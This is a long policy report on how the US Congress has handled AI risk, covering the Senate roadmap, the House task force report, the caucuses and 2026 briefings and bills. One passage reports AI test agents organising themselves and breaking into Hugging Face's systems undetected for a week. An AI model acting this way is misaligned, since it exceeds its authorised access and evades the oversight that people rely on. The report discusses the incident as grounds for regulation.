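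The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against wasteful government spending, had a more mixed reaction. Londoño (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, thanked the senators on the group's behalf for avoiding "apocalyptic" arguments. He thought a government trying to make AI work well would write better rules than one trying only to stop it from going wrong. He also approved of applying existing laws before passing new ones. But he called much of the proposed spending a poor use of taxpayers' money and complained that the senators hadn't settled who would be liable for what people make with AI tools.

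Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, thought the roadmap put too much emphasis on apocalyptic risks. According to Miller and Hendrix, he attributed the possible export controls and the secrecy regime modelled on the one for nuclear weapons to "overhyped" and unproven fears. The economist Tyler Cowen, a guest at the second forum, cited the roadmap as a sign that the AI safety movement was fading. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that the roadmap contained nearly all of the movement's important proposals under other names, and considered it closer to a win than a loss.

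Londoño was right about the vocabulary, and Mittelsteadt and Mowshowitz were right that some of the proposals are severe. But neither the vocabulary nor the proposals show that the senators feared extinction, because, as Mowshowitz noted, ordinary national security concerns are enough to justify the measures. His claim to something like a win is more doubtful, since most of the proposals he counted were requests for further study, and they didn't include licensing or the power to halt a system.

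### Civil society's shadow report

Civil rights and consumer advocates were mostly angry. They mainly objected that the senators had been specific about money but vague about people's rights, and few complained that the roadmap left out extinction scenarios. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Damon Hewitt, whose Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had attended the fifth forum, said the roadmap was more like a treadmill. Janet Haven, who had asked for enforceable rules at the eighth forum, called it "a warmed-over white paper". Miller and Hendrix collected these responses the day after publication.

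On 20 May, a coalition including Accountable Tech and AI Now published *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a rival to the Senate roadmap known as the shadow report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) said that it and 52 other organisations and individuals backed the report. Of the 13 groups that contributed to it, only Color of Change had taken part in the forums.

The contributors declined to analyse the roadmap in depth, calling it "futile" to engage with the product of a process that had catered to corporations. Instead, they organised 206 existing resources under 11 headings to show that Congress already had enough evidence to legislate. The headings include racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, competition and climate change, but not catastrophic risk.

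They blamed the result on the process, noting that 41% of the forums' participants had ties to the technology industry. That figure probably comes from Miller's count for the first six forums, though the share for all nine is similar. Their description of the roadmap's contents is fair in one important respect, since the senators committed to a spending target but not to any new regulatory requirement. Calling the forums nothing but delay is less fair, because committees were free to write bills throughout. Miller and Hendrix also quote Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who hoped the sessions had at least left senators better informed. Public Knowledge considered the roadmap an important step forward that left key questions open, and supported many of the shadow report's goals.

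Mowshowitz thought companies had more to fear from the passages on everyday harms than from those on catastrophe. The senators wrote that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque one "may be unacceptable". They also wanted companies to take "reasonable steps" to consider risks to children. Rules like these would affect far more businesses than rules for a few of the largest models. Civil rights groups wanted such rules but saw no sign that the senators would insist on them.

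### Where the critics agreed

The Future of Life Institute, whose president Max Tegmark had attended the second forum, published its response on 17 June. It praised the senators' "remarkable grasp" of the questions but feared that leaving the answers to committees would delay legislation until it was too late. It also pointed out that the senators had formed their group because AI didn't fit any one committee's jurisdiction, yet were now sending the problem back to the committees.

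Its own recommendations restored much of what the senators had dropped. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to prove that those systems were safe enough to release. Independent auditors, working for the government or accredited by it, could forbid a release. A central federal authority would oversee these systems and advise other agencies, perhaps starting inside the Commerce or Energy Department to save time. The developers would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute justified this by arguing that nobody can guard against unforeseeable risks.

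AI Now, which worries much more about corporate power and discrimination than about extinction, made a similar demand. Its co-directors, Kak and Myers West, wanted companies to have to show that a product is safe before releasing it. The shadow report likewise called for vendors to show, before deployment, why a system was beneficial. The groups had different harms in mind and would have argued over what to test for, but they all wanted to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Russell and Bengio had asked for the same shift at the eighth forum, and the senators had proposed no such requirement.

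### The senators' reply

Schumer answered the complaints about missing detail by saying that the committees were supposed to write the bills. He had already promised in June 2023 that committees would lead on legislation, and earlier in May 2024, before the roadmap came out, he told a conference that "we're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan", Miller and colleagues report. After its release, he expected that committees might produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year, according to Frazier.

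That left about seven months, with an election in the middle. The senators gave the committees no deadlines and, apart from Appropriations, didn't say which committee should do what. The shadow report added that Schumer, as majority leader, decided which bills reached the Senate floor, so he could have done more than encourage the committees.

His reply explains why the roadmap contains no draft legislation, but not why the senators were firmer on some subjects than on others. They named six pending bills with approval, in whole or in part, covering research, prize competitions, small business loans, employment data and financial regulation, but named none in the sections on AI risks and national security.

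## What did the House task force do, and how did its report treat catastrophic risk?

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House task force on 20 February 2024, almost three months before the four senators published their roadmap. They received its report on 17 December. Johnson said he and Jeffries had wanted the United States to keep leading in a technology that could rapidly transform the economy and national security, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

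The task force members treated catastrophic risk quite differently from the senators. Their report has no chapter on it. They asked lawmakers to concentrate on demonstrable harms and preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee particular industries.

### Twenty-four members, more than 100 experts

The task force had twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, so neither party could outvote the other, as the majority usually can on a standing committee. The law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the report as the consensus of all 24 members, who came from 20 committees. The members also consulted the committees of jurisdiction.

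The House's approach to committee jurisdiction was more promising than the Senate's. The four senators wrote their roadmap before sending it to the committees, while members of many House committees helped shape the task force's recommendations from the start. But a committee's chair still decides which bills to take up, and had no obligation to follow the task force's advice.

The members met with more than 100 experts, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). The senators had heard from more people, 169, but on only six days. The House experts included business leaders, government officials, technical experts, academics and legal scholars, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). That description doesn't mention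 unions or advocacy groups, whereas the senators had wanted people from civil society at every forum.

Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said the task force had consulted her, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, and Sorelle Friedler, who sits on an advisory council at Wiley's organisation. Her statement is one of fifteen in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), compiled for Tech Policy Press.

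Wiley, Hewitt and Ballantyne had each attended at least one Senate forum. Three people are too few to show that an invitation from one chamber led to one from the other, and Congress would probably have consulted their organisations anyway. Ballantyne had attended the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, as a labour representative rather than a specialist in catastrophic risk.

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules for the most advanced AI systems. He praised the task force's "extensive stakeholder engagement" but didn't say whether his group took part.

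### Findings, recommendations and principles

The report has 15 chapters, 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to its own description of its contents, which Iyer and Hendrix quote. *House AI Task Force Releases Policy Plan* (2024), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also gives 89 recommendations, as does the magazine Government Technology. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) incorrectly gives 85.

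In their article, Iyer and Hendrix put the report's length at 253 pages but quote a contributor who puts it at 273. Most likely, one figure is the last printed page number and the other counts every page in the file.

The report's 15 chapters cover government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity (ways to show where an image or recording came from), open and closed models, energy, small business, agriculture, health care and financial services. Catastrophic risk has no chapter of its own, so it could come up only within one of these. The Senate roadmap, about an eighth as long, has a separate section on AI risks.

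The members also adopted general principles for judging AI policy. They wanted lawmakers to ask first whether an AI problem is really new, to promote innovation, to protect people against risk, and to keep humans at the centre of policy. Government agencies were to set an example in their own use of AI. Regulation was to go sector by sector, and Congress was to legislate in small steps. Most of these principles are hard to object to, but the ones on novelty, sector-by-sector regulation and small steps have real consequences for catastrophic risk.

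### New risks and demonstrable harms

Asking whether a problem is new helps Congress avoid passing a law that already exists. Lending law, for example, already forbids a bank from using an AI program that unfairly turns down Black applicants. Congress may need to give regulators better tools, but it doesn't need to decide again whether lenders may discriminate. A program that could copy itself to other computers and resist removal would raise questions that older laws were not written to address.

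Catastrophic risk does rather well on this test. Green-Lowe was pleased that the members had recognised some risks as "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". He also welcomed their view that lawmakers need to look harder at how well existing regulation deals with recently emerged issues. Safety groups can cite both passages when they ask for new rules.

But the members also wanted lawmakers to respond to concrete, "demonstrable" harms, a standard that catastrophic risk struggles to meet. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, praised them for putting such harms ahead of "speculative risks" and for rejecting "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios". Chilson had an interest in reading the report that way, but Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who wanted much stricter rules, also approved of an approach aimed at "real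 – not speculative – harms". Because the two had such different aims, their shared description of the report's emphasis is probably right.

Chilson and Venzke liked it for different reasons. Chilson wanted to keep regulators away from companies that hadn't hurt anyone. Venzke wanted Congress to act on discrimination and surveillance that he said were already harming people, including police use of facial recognition. Andrew Ng and Janet Haven had found similar common ground at the eighth Senate forum, with the same limits.

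Chilson's word "rejecting" may go too far, because setting priorities this way doesn't require concluding that a catastrophe can't happen. Still, the two tests are in tension, because the newer a danger is, the less evidence there will be that it has harmed anyone. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic had told the senators that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. If he was right, a Congress that waited for demonstrated harm would learn about those problems late.

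The effect of emphasizing demonstrable harm depends on what counts as a demonstration. Suppose testers find that a model gives a novice accurate help with making a pathogen. A strict reader would call the harm speculative because nobody has been hurt. A more sensible reader would say that the testers have demonstrated a dangerous ability, which should be enough to justify precautions. On that reading, the emphasis on demonstrable harm is a reason to test models thoroughly.

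The task force members wanted the government to gather better evidence about which AI dangers to privacy, safety, elections or national security are real. Venzke welcomed this request and compared it to a recommendation from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, that the government build the capacity to monitor and assess harm from AI. Such monitoring could detect early signs of a catastrophic danger if someone was looking for them and had access to the models.

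### Regulation by sector, in small steps

Under a sectoral approach, existing agencies regulate AI within their own fields, so banking regulators deal with AI in lending and health regulators with AI in medical devices. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thought this made oversight "both practical and precise", since agencies would get the tools and expertise for the problems they face. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the task force's findings closely matched its own call for sector-specific, risk-based rules.

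These groups had good reasons to approve. An agency that has spent decades on medical devices will probably judge a diagnostic program better than a new AI agency would, and companies already know how to deal with the existing agency. Relying on existing agencies also lets Congress avoid a long argument about where to put a new regulator.

Like use-based rules, the approach works much less well for general-purpose models, because no regulator of hospitals, banks or airlines would be responsible for checking whether a model could help someone design a virus. The senators had favoured rules based on what a system can do, so the two chambers gave committees different advice on this point.

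A better argument for small steps is that Congress knows little about what AI will be able to do in five years, and a large law that turned out to be wrong could be very hard to repeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute liked that the members avoided "one-size-fits-all silver-bullet solutions", and Chilson thought step-by-step regulation suited a technology that has so many uses and changes so quickly.

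Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, made the best argument against the approach. She called it "ex-post", meaning that the law responds only after the damage, and said it left out basic guardrails, transparency requirements and attention to safety early in development. She pointed to social media as a warning, because Congress had waited more than 20 years there.

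Her main concern was protecting users, especially children, but her argument applies more strongly to catastrophic risk. If a company's chatbot harms a child, a court can order the company to pay, and the threat of further cases may make other companies more careful. No court could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and the developer might go bankrupt long before paying for even a small part of the damage. Society can rely less on punishment afterwards as the possible harm grows, which is a reason to want proof of safety in advance, as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell did at the eighth forum.

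A step-by-step approach can include early precautions. Congress could start with a small law requiring the largest developers to test their models for a few extreme dangers and report the results. The principle therefore allows rules on catastrophic risk, though opponents of such rules can easily use it to argue for delay.

### Testing and open models

Green-Lowe singled out further investment in standards, evaluations and research as helpful for reducing risk. Chilson praised the same part of the report because the members wanted industry to lead. He said that current tests of AI systems often rely on "vibes" more than verifiable results, and that the members favoured a bottom-up process in which companies, researchers and others agree on standards based on technical merit.

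Both men could be satisfied because better tests are useful whether or not a law requires them. A company can use them to improve its products, and a regulator can later make them a condition for release, as a group like Green-Lowe's would have hoped. Someone who opposes regulation can support them in the belief that voluntary testing will be enough.

Three groups thought the report didn't go far enough and wanted companies to do more before releasing AI systems. Willmary Escoto of the digital-rights group Access Now, who said her organisation was still reading the report, suggested requiring companies to assess an algorithm's likely effects before they deploy it. Wiley listed regular testing and assessment among the "notable gaps". Fazlullah wanted companies to build in safety from the start. A requirement to assess systems in advance could also cover mass-casualty weapons, though none of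 the three was talking about those.

The senators had gone a little further here, by asking committees to work out when the law should require pre-deployment evaluation.

The members were friendlier to developers of open models than the senators, who had raised the possibility of export controls and classification. Chilson said the members supported open source. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress reported that they saw open models as a possible source of innovation and wanted evidence-based analysis of the risks of deploying them. Venzke thought they had been suitably cautious on the subject.

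Asking for evidence before restricting open models is reasonable, because restrictions would immediately hurt academics and small companies. But timing matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a company that discovers its chatbot can help with a cyberattack can quickly change the chatbot, but not the copies of an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Evidence gathered after release would help with decisions about the next model, but would be nearly useless for the current one. So the analysis Nelson describes would have to happen before release to do much good against the worst risks.

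### What the members left undecided on state laws

The task force gave preemption a chapter. Castro and Thierer broadly agreed about regulation and both wanted preemption, but they had opposite impressions of the chapter. Castro thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing a "patchwork of state laws" with one national framework, while Thierer complained that the report "completely punts" on the question. The two accounts are compatible, since the members could describe the advantages of preemption without asking Congress to use it.

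Thierer thought this could make all the good recommendations irrelevant. Colorado had passed an AI law in May 2024, Connecticut had almost passed one, and a similar proposal was circulating in Texas. He expected many more in 2025 and compared them to the European Union's technology rules, which he considered disastrous. Chilson liked the report more than Thierer did but agreed that Congress still had to deal with a "growing thicket" of state laws. Thierer overstated the damage, because research funding, technical standards and rules for the government's own use of AI don't depend on state laws. His point is stronger for companies that sell the same product in every state.

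The ACLU wanted Congress to leave the states alone as far as possible. Venzke argued that states had long tried new policies before Congress did, especially on technology, and that federal law should set a minimum they could exceed. Fazlullah also asked for a strong national minimum that supported the states' efforts.

Preemption affects catastrophic risk as well as consumer protection. If Congress set a minimum standard, a state could still require developers to test their most powerful models more strictly. If Congress set a maximum, or overrode state laws without replacing them, no state could make up for a weak federal law. The members left the choice open, which kept their agreement intact but gave Congress little guidance for the disputes over preemption in 2025 and 2026.

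### A warmer reception than the roadmap's

Iyer and Hendrix collected reactions from fifteen people at 14 organisations, two of whom wrote for the Lawyers' Committee. Eight of the 14 organisations had held seats at the Senate forums. Eleven of the fifteen people came from civil rights, consumer and progressive groups, three from market-oriented groups, and only Green-Lowe from a group focused on catastrophic risk. The collection is therefore a good guide to opinion among civil rights groups but not among safety groups.

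Civil rights groups were much happier with the report than they had been with the Senate roadmap in May. Hewitt, who had compared the roadmap to a treadmill, was pleased that the task force's members had confirmed what his organisation had "been saying for years", that Congress must stop AI from violating civil rights. Wiley thanked Jeffries and Lieu for making sure that the task force considered the subject. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the discussion of bias and privacy. She also reminded the incoming Trump administration that Congress had passed a law in 2020 requiring rules for the government's own use of AI.

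The report deserved some of this praise. The task force had given civil rights a full chapter, while the senators had scattered the subject across their roadmap. Politics may also have contributed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House. Twelve House Republicans had just agreed to a document that treated AI discrimination as a real problem, so advocates had good reason to praise it publicly and hold those members to it.

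They were less satisfied with the remedies. Hewitt and Venzke both asked Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill against discrimination by automated systems. Hewitt's colleague Alex Ault warned against writing "blank checks" for AI development while communities of colour suffered the consequences. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute was the harshest critic. She found "few meaningful policy recommendations" in the report's 253 pages and said it heavily favoured faster adoption of AI, even in fields where its benefits were unproven.

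Brennan also objected to the prominence of national security and energy supply, noting that Congress had passed the annual defence bill that same week, with provisions to speed up the military's use of AI. Safety groups should take her objection seriously, even though she came to it for different reasons. National security can be a reason to test dangerous models before release, which is partly how the senators had treated it, but it can equally be a reason to build and deploy them sooner. A lawmaker who agrees that AI is "a critical component of national security" could favour either approach.

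None of the fifteen mentioned extinction, AGI, loss of control, or biological or chemical weapons. Most of them commented on only a few chapters, so the task force may still have covered these subjects, but the debate was about other things. After the Senate roadmap, several commentators had argued over whether it was too apocalyptic or not apocalyptic enough. Of these fifteen, only Chilson brought up doom, and he welcomed its absence.

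Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS wrote that the real "x-risk", the safety movement's shorthand for existential risk, was the lack of data privacy, because it exposed people to manipulation and surveillance on a scale that threatened a free society. She also argued that AI systems don't only repeat old forms of discrimination but can develop unexpected and even arbitrary preferences. MacCleery was worried about housing, jobs and criminal justice, but like Bengio, who was worried about loss of control, she wanted someone to check what a system had learned before people relied on it.

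Green-Lowe's statement was almost entirely favourable. He called the report a landmark and agreed with the task force's members that "a thoughtful, risk-based approach" could promote innovation. He didn't complain about the lack of mandatory testing, which is surprising because he led a group that wanted binding rules. He may have judged that general support for reducing risk was the most he could get from a task force split evenly between Republicans and Democrats. He also had to work with the same members in the next Congress, so his praise is weak evidence that the report satisfied him.

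### The case for a consensus document

Lieu argued that the report gave Congress a foundation for leading in AI innovation and for having "appropriate guardrails to protect Americans". Kudrin and colleagues report that Lieu called it "only the first step" and stressed that members with a wide range of political views had produced it. The task force described the document as a blueprint and "not the final word on AI".

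His case has some merit, because a recommendation that twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats have already accepted is a reasonable place to start looking for votes in both parties. A new majority would also find it harder to dismiss as the other side's idea. Nelson, who thought Congress had mostly failed to act on AI, said the report showed that responsible use was a shared goal and that the next Congress was the time to legislate.

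The drawback was that members could set aside whatever they couldn't agree on. Preemption was one example. Courtney Radsch, director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, saw another in competition policy, which the members had moved to an appendix as a topic for the future. This surprised her because a few companies already dominated chips, computing power, data and talent, and she thought this concentration endangered national security. Bengio had similarly warned the senators about a single company controlling the most capable system.

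Radsch also attacked the chapter on intellectual property. The members had repeated AI companies' claim that protecting the rights in their training material could be extremely difficult at scale, and they preferred to leave the matter to the courts. She replied that food companies must work out the calories in their products, even though that was once difficult too. The same reply would work against a developer who said that proving a model safe was too hard, and Russell had made much the same argument to the senators. Getting 24 members of both parties to agree with it would not have been easy.

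### The House report and the Senate roadmap compared

The Computing Research Association called the House and Senate documents similar, and their general aims were. Both called for more research, better standards and continued American leadership, and neither proposed a licensing system. They differed more on catastrophic risk. A safety group looking for a passage to show a committee would find more useful material in the Senate's 31 pages than in the principles the House members adopted, although twelve Republicans openly supported the House document and only two openly supported the Senate's.

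| | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | House report, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it? | Two Democrats and two Republicans | Twelve Democrats and twelve Republicans |
| Where does catastrophic risk belong? | In a section on AI risks and in the section on national security | In no chapter of its own |
| What should rules depend on? | What an AI system can do | The sector that uses it, and whether the problem is new |
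| How much evidence should lawmakers want? | Enough to define AGI and estimate its risks before making policy | Demonstrable harm, with more effort to understand other risks |
| Who should test models? | Companies, with a framework for when the law should require it | A process led by industry, with more investment in standards and evaluations |
| What about open models? | Study the consequences of release; consider export controls and classification for powerful systems | Support them, and analyse their risks on the evidence |

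## What do the bipartisan caucuses offer, and which cross-party venues remain?

The House and Senate AI caucuses are older than both the AI Insight Forums and the House task force, and both were still active in 2026. Neither caucus has to deliver a report, so they have no obvious end point.

### Two caucuses

House members founded the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in 2017. As of 2 February 2026, its officers were Democrats Don Beyer and Doris Matsui and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Michael McCaul, according to the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026). The register doesn't give the caucus's size because each caucus keeps its own membership list.

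The register names an aide for each officer, so a policy group can find out whom to call, but that aide may be busy with other subjects. Obernolte is an officer of at least three other caucuses, on 5G networks, public higher education in California and new forms of air transport, and the aide who handles AI for him also handles air transport.

Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, set up the Senate's AI caucus on 13 March 2019, according to Aviation Week's *Two U.S. Senators Create Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. It began with three senators from each party. FedScoop's *Senate's new AI caucus will work toward 'responsible policy'* reported that they wanted to help members and their staff connect with outside AI experts. When Portman returned as a guest at the ninth AI Insight Forum, he described the purpose a little differently, recalling in *Written Statement of Senator Rob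 Portman* (2023) that he and Heinrich had seen a need for "in-house expertise and leadership". The two aims are compatible, but a caucus without staff can consult outside experts much more easily than it can develop its own expertise.

Mike Rounds later took over from Portman as co-chair. The Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, an undated web page, lists 17 members. Two, Mike Braun and Mitt Romney, have left the Senate. The other 15 are ten Democrats and five Republicans, including Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young. Those three hosted the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer, who was not in the caucus. The caucus may have mattered more as a place where the three learned to work together than for anything it did in its own name. It claims credit for 15 laws, eight of which Portman dated to 2020 in Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021).

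### Why caucuses need outside help

A House caucus can register with the Committee on House Administration as a "congressional member organization", but the House gives it no budget, staff or corporate identity of its own. Other groups of members never register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations* (2015). The Senate neither officially recognises nor funds its caucuses, according to MDWiki's *Caucuses of the United States Congress*.

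The officers' aides therefore have to do the work alongside their other duties. If a caucus holds a briefing on biological risks, someone has to choose the speakers, write the background paper and perhaps suggest wording for a bill. A think tank with several AI specialists can do all of that within a few days, and has a strong incentive to offer.

This arrangement requires few resources and is often useful, but it favours groups that can afford specialists. Members may hear mostly from whoever volunteers, and they have less reason than a committee to seek out opposing views. The four hosts of the AI Insight Forums at least published their guests' names and statements, whereas a caucus can hold a private briefing without publishing anything.

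### How policy groups have used them

The clearest example is SeedAI, a nonprofit policy organisation. Under two earlier co-chairs, Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez, the Congressional AI Caucus announced AI Across America, a project to make AI education, training and research available to communities around the country. The caucus planned to run a series of forums with SeedAI, featuring experts from different disciplines, regions and social backgrounds. This gave SeedAI a reason to work with the caucus's leaders for months, which is more useful than a single meeting. SeedAI also took part in the second AI Insight Forum in 2023, though its work with the caucus may not have been the reason.

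A group can also work directly with one member from each party, without going through a caucus. In 2020 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, worked on a national AI strategy with Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat.

The CREATE AI Act shows how long such work can take. It would authorise a shared computing pool called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI did much to advance the idea, according to the *Read Out* from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Congress then passed a law, one of the 15 that the Senate caucus claims, creating a task force to plan the resource. The task force reported in January 2023, and Heinrich introduced the CREATE AI Act that July to carry out many of its recommendations. Beyer and Obernolte reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. In September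 2026 they were still asking House leaders to act on it.

Heinrich and Portman had similarly drafted a bill to implement recommendations from the final report of the NSCAI, the federal advisory commission, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*. The NSCAI was a government body, not a policy group, but policy groups can learn from its success with the caucus's leaders. Like the research resource task force, it gave legislators who had few AI specialists a detailed plan they could turn into a bill.

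Beyer, a caucus leader, used outside research on catastrophic risk when he led the September 2026 letter from ten representatives to House leaders, but there is no sign that the researchers helped him. The representatives cited an independent review, published on 26 August, which described how hundreds of OpenAI's test agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had organised themselves and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't notice for a week, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. The representatives concluded that Congress couldn't rely on companies to evaluate and report on themselves.

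As remedies, the letter's signers named the CREATE AI Act and three bills on public reporting about AI models, risk management in federal agencies, and AI's effects on the environment. Public reporting might help outsiders notice a dangerous system, but none of the four bills is aimed mainly at agents that escape. Beyer had written or co-led all four by the time he joined the House task force in 2024, according to the Augusta Free Press' *Rep. Don Beyer to serve on bipartisan task force on artificial intelligence*. Members of Congress commonly respond to a crisis by promoting bills they already have, so a policy group that wants a particular safety rule benefits from having it drafted before the next incident.

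The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is now a more natural place for groups concerned with catastrophic risk to take such drafts. Beyer, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran launched it on 19 November 2026, so it doesn't have much of a record yet.

### What became of the forum and the task force

In June 2025, six months after the House task force published its report, Beyer said that members were uncertain whether there would be a second task force. Republicans and Democrats had been "encouraging" Speaker Mike Johnson to create one, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). As late as September 2026, Saxena described Obernolte as the task force's chair. Saxena may have meant that Johnson had renewed it, or may have used an old title.

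The AI Working Group consisted of four senators who had agreed to work together, so it had no charter to renew. Schumer stopped being majority leader in January 2025 and could no longer schedule votes on its ideas. By September 2026 two senators were asking for a new body to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, so the four were probably no longer doing so.

A small set of people has remained, and they keep turning up together. Beyer has belonged to at least five groups on AI: the older House caucus, the new safety caucus, the House task force, the New Democrat Coalition's working group, and a bipartisan working group under Kevin McCarthy, Johnson's predecessor as speaker. A policy group that had won his trust would have had a contact in each.

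### Single-party bodies

The New Democrat Coalition, a group of House Democrats, had its own AI working group in the 2023–24 Congress. The coalition's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group* lists at least 25 members, including Beyer as one of five vice chairs. The group was slightly larger than the House task force but had no Republicans.

House Democrats created a more prominent body, the Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, in December 2025. Its five members are Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren. Hakeem Jeffries said its purpose was to work out what needed to be done and then "present an aggressive framework", according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*.

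A one-party commission like this can agree on things that a cross-party one can't. The House task force left preemption open because its members had to satisfy both parties, whereas five Democrats need to satisfy only their own. The drawback is that the party will later need Republican votes in the Senate or President Trump's signature. A policy group can use the commission to influence what Democrats propose, but will learn little there about what could pass.

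Truthout's main complaint is about money. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for the AI industry, endorsed Gottheimer in April 2026. The fund's top backers include the technology investor Ron Conway, who with his wife gave $44,000 to Lofgren's fundraising committee and $14,000 directly to her campaign. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called it tone-deaf to let the industry's favourite Democrats lead on AI.

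The donations are a fair reason to watch what the commission recommends, but they don't show that donors chose its members. Jeffries had good reasons to pick both Lofgren, who is a senior member of the House Science Committee, and Lieu, who worked on the House task force. Lieu and Moran have also introduced one of the stricter safety bills of 2026.

### The September 2026 briefing

Members of Congress can also hold briefings without forming a group. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who had proposed a pause in AI development, invited colleagues to a one-hour briefing on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

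Like the AI Insight Forums, the briefing was closed to the public. It wasn't a formal hearing, so nobody kept a record or testified under oath, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), and the public knows only what people told reporters afterwards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC News, quotes Hinton as giving Congress "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He said this was because AI had begun to design better AI, which he expected to get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl".

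Sanders invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean broadcaster's account of the NBC report. Few Republicans want to follow Sanders on AI, but having hosts from both parties evidently doesn't guarantee Republican attendance either. Two Republicans co-hosted the eighth AI Insight Forum, on the same subject, and Gabby Miller's record of it names no other Republican senator.

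The format differed more than the turnout. At the eighth forum, Andrew Ng and Martin Casado had told senators that the fears were exaggerated. None of the three speakers Curi named was likely to do that. Sanders's guests could make their case at greater length, but the members heard fewer informed objections.

Kennedy left worried and said even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity would be worth taking seriously, though he didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. He asked the Senate to pass his bill to keep AI agents under human control. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

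Yoshua Bengio asked for a government off-switch at the eighth forum, but the four senators left it out of their roadmap. Less than two and a half years later, Lieu, the Democrat who had co-chaired the House task force, and Moran, a Republican, proposed a similar measure. Their bill would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would set out how the government could order a shutdown.

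The cross-party talks with the best chance of producing a law were taking place outside the caucuses that month. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill on catastrophic risks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Majority Leader John Thune and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also took part. Unlike a caucus, these four senators could together schedule a markup and a floor vote. Cruz said it was still unclear whether they could agree.

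### Proposals for the next Congress

On 24 September 2026, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat and member of the Senate caucus, asked Thune and Schumer for a bipartisan select committee on AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports Luján's view that caucuses, task forces and working groups had helped lawmakers learn, but couldn't replace a standing institution that develops expertise and oversees the industry continuously. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had made a similar request on 9 September.

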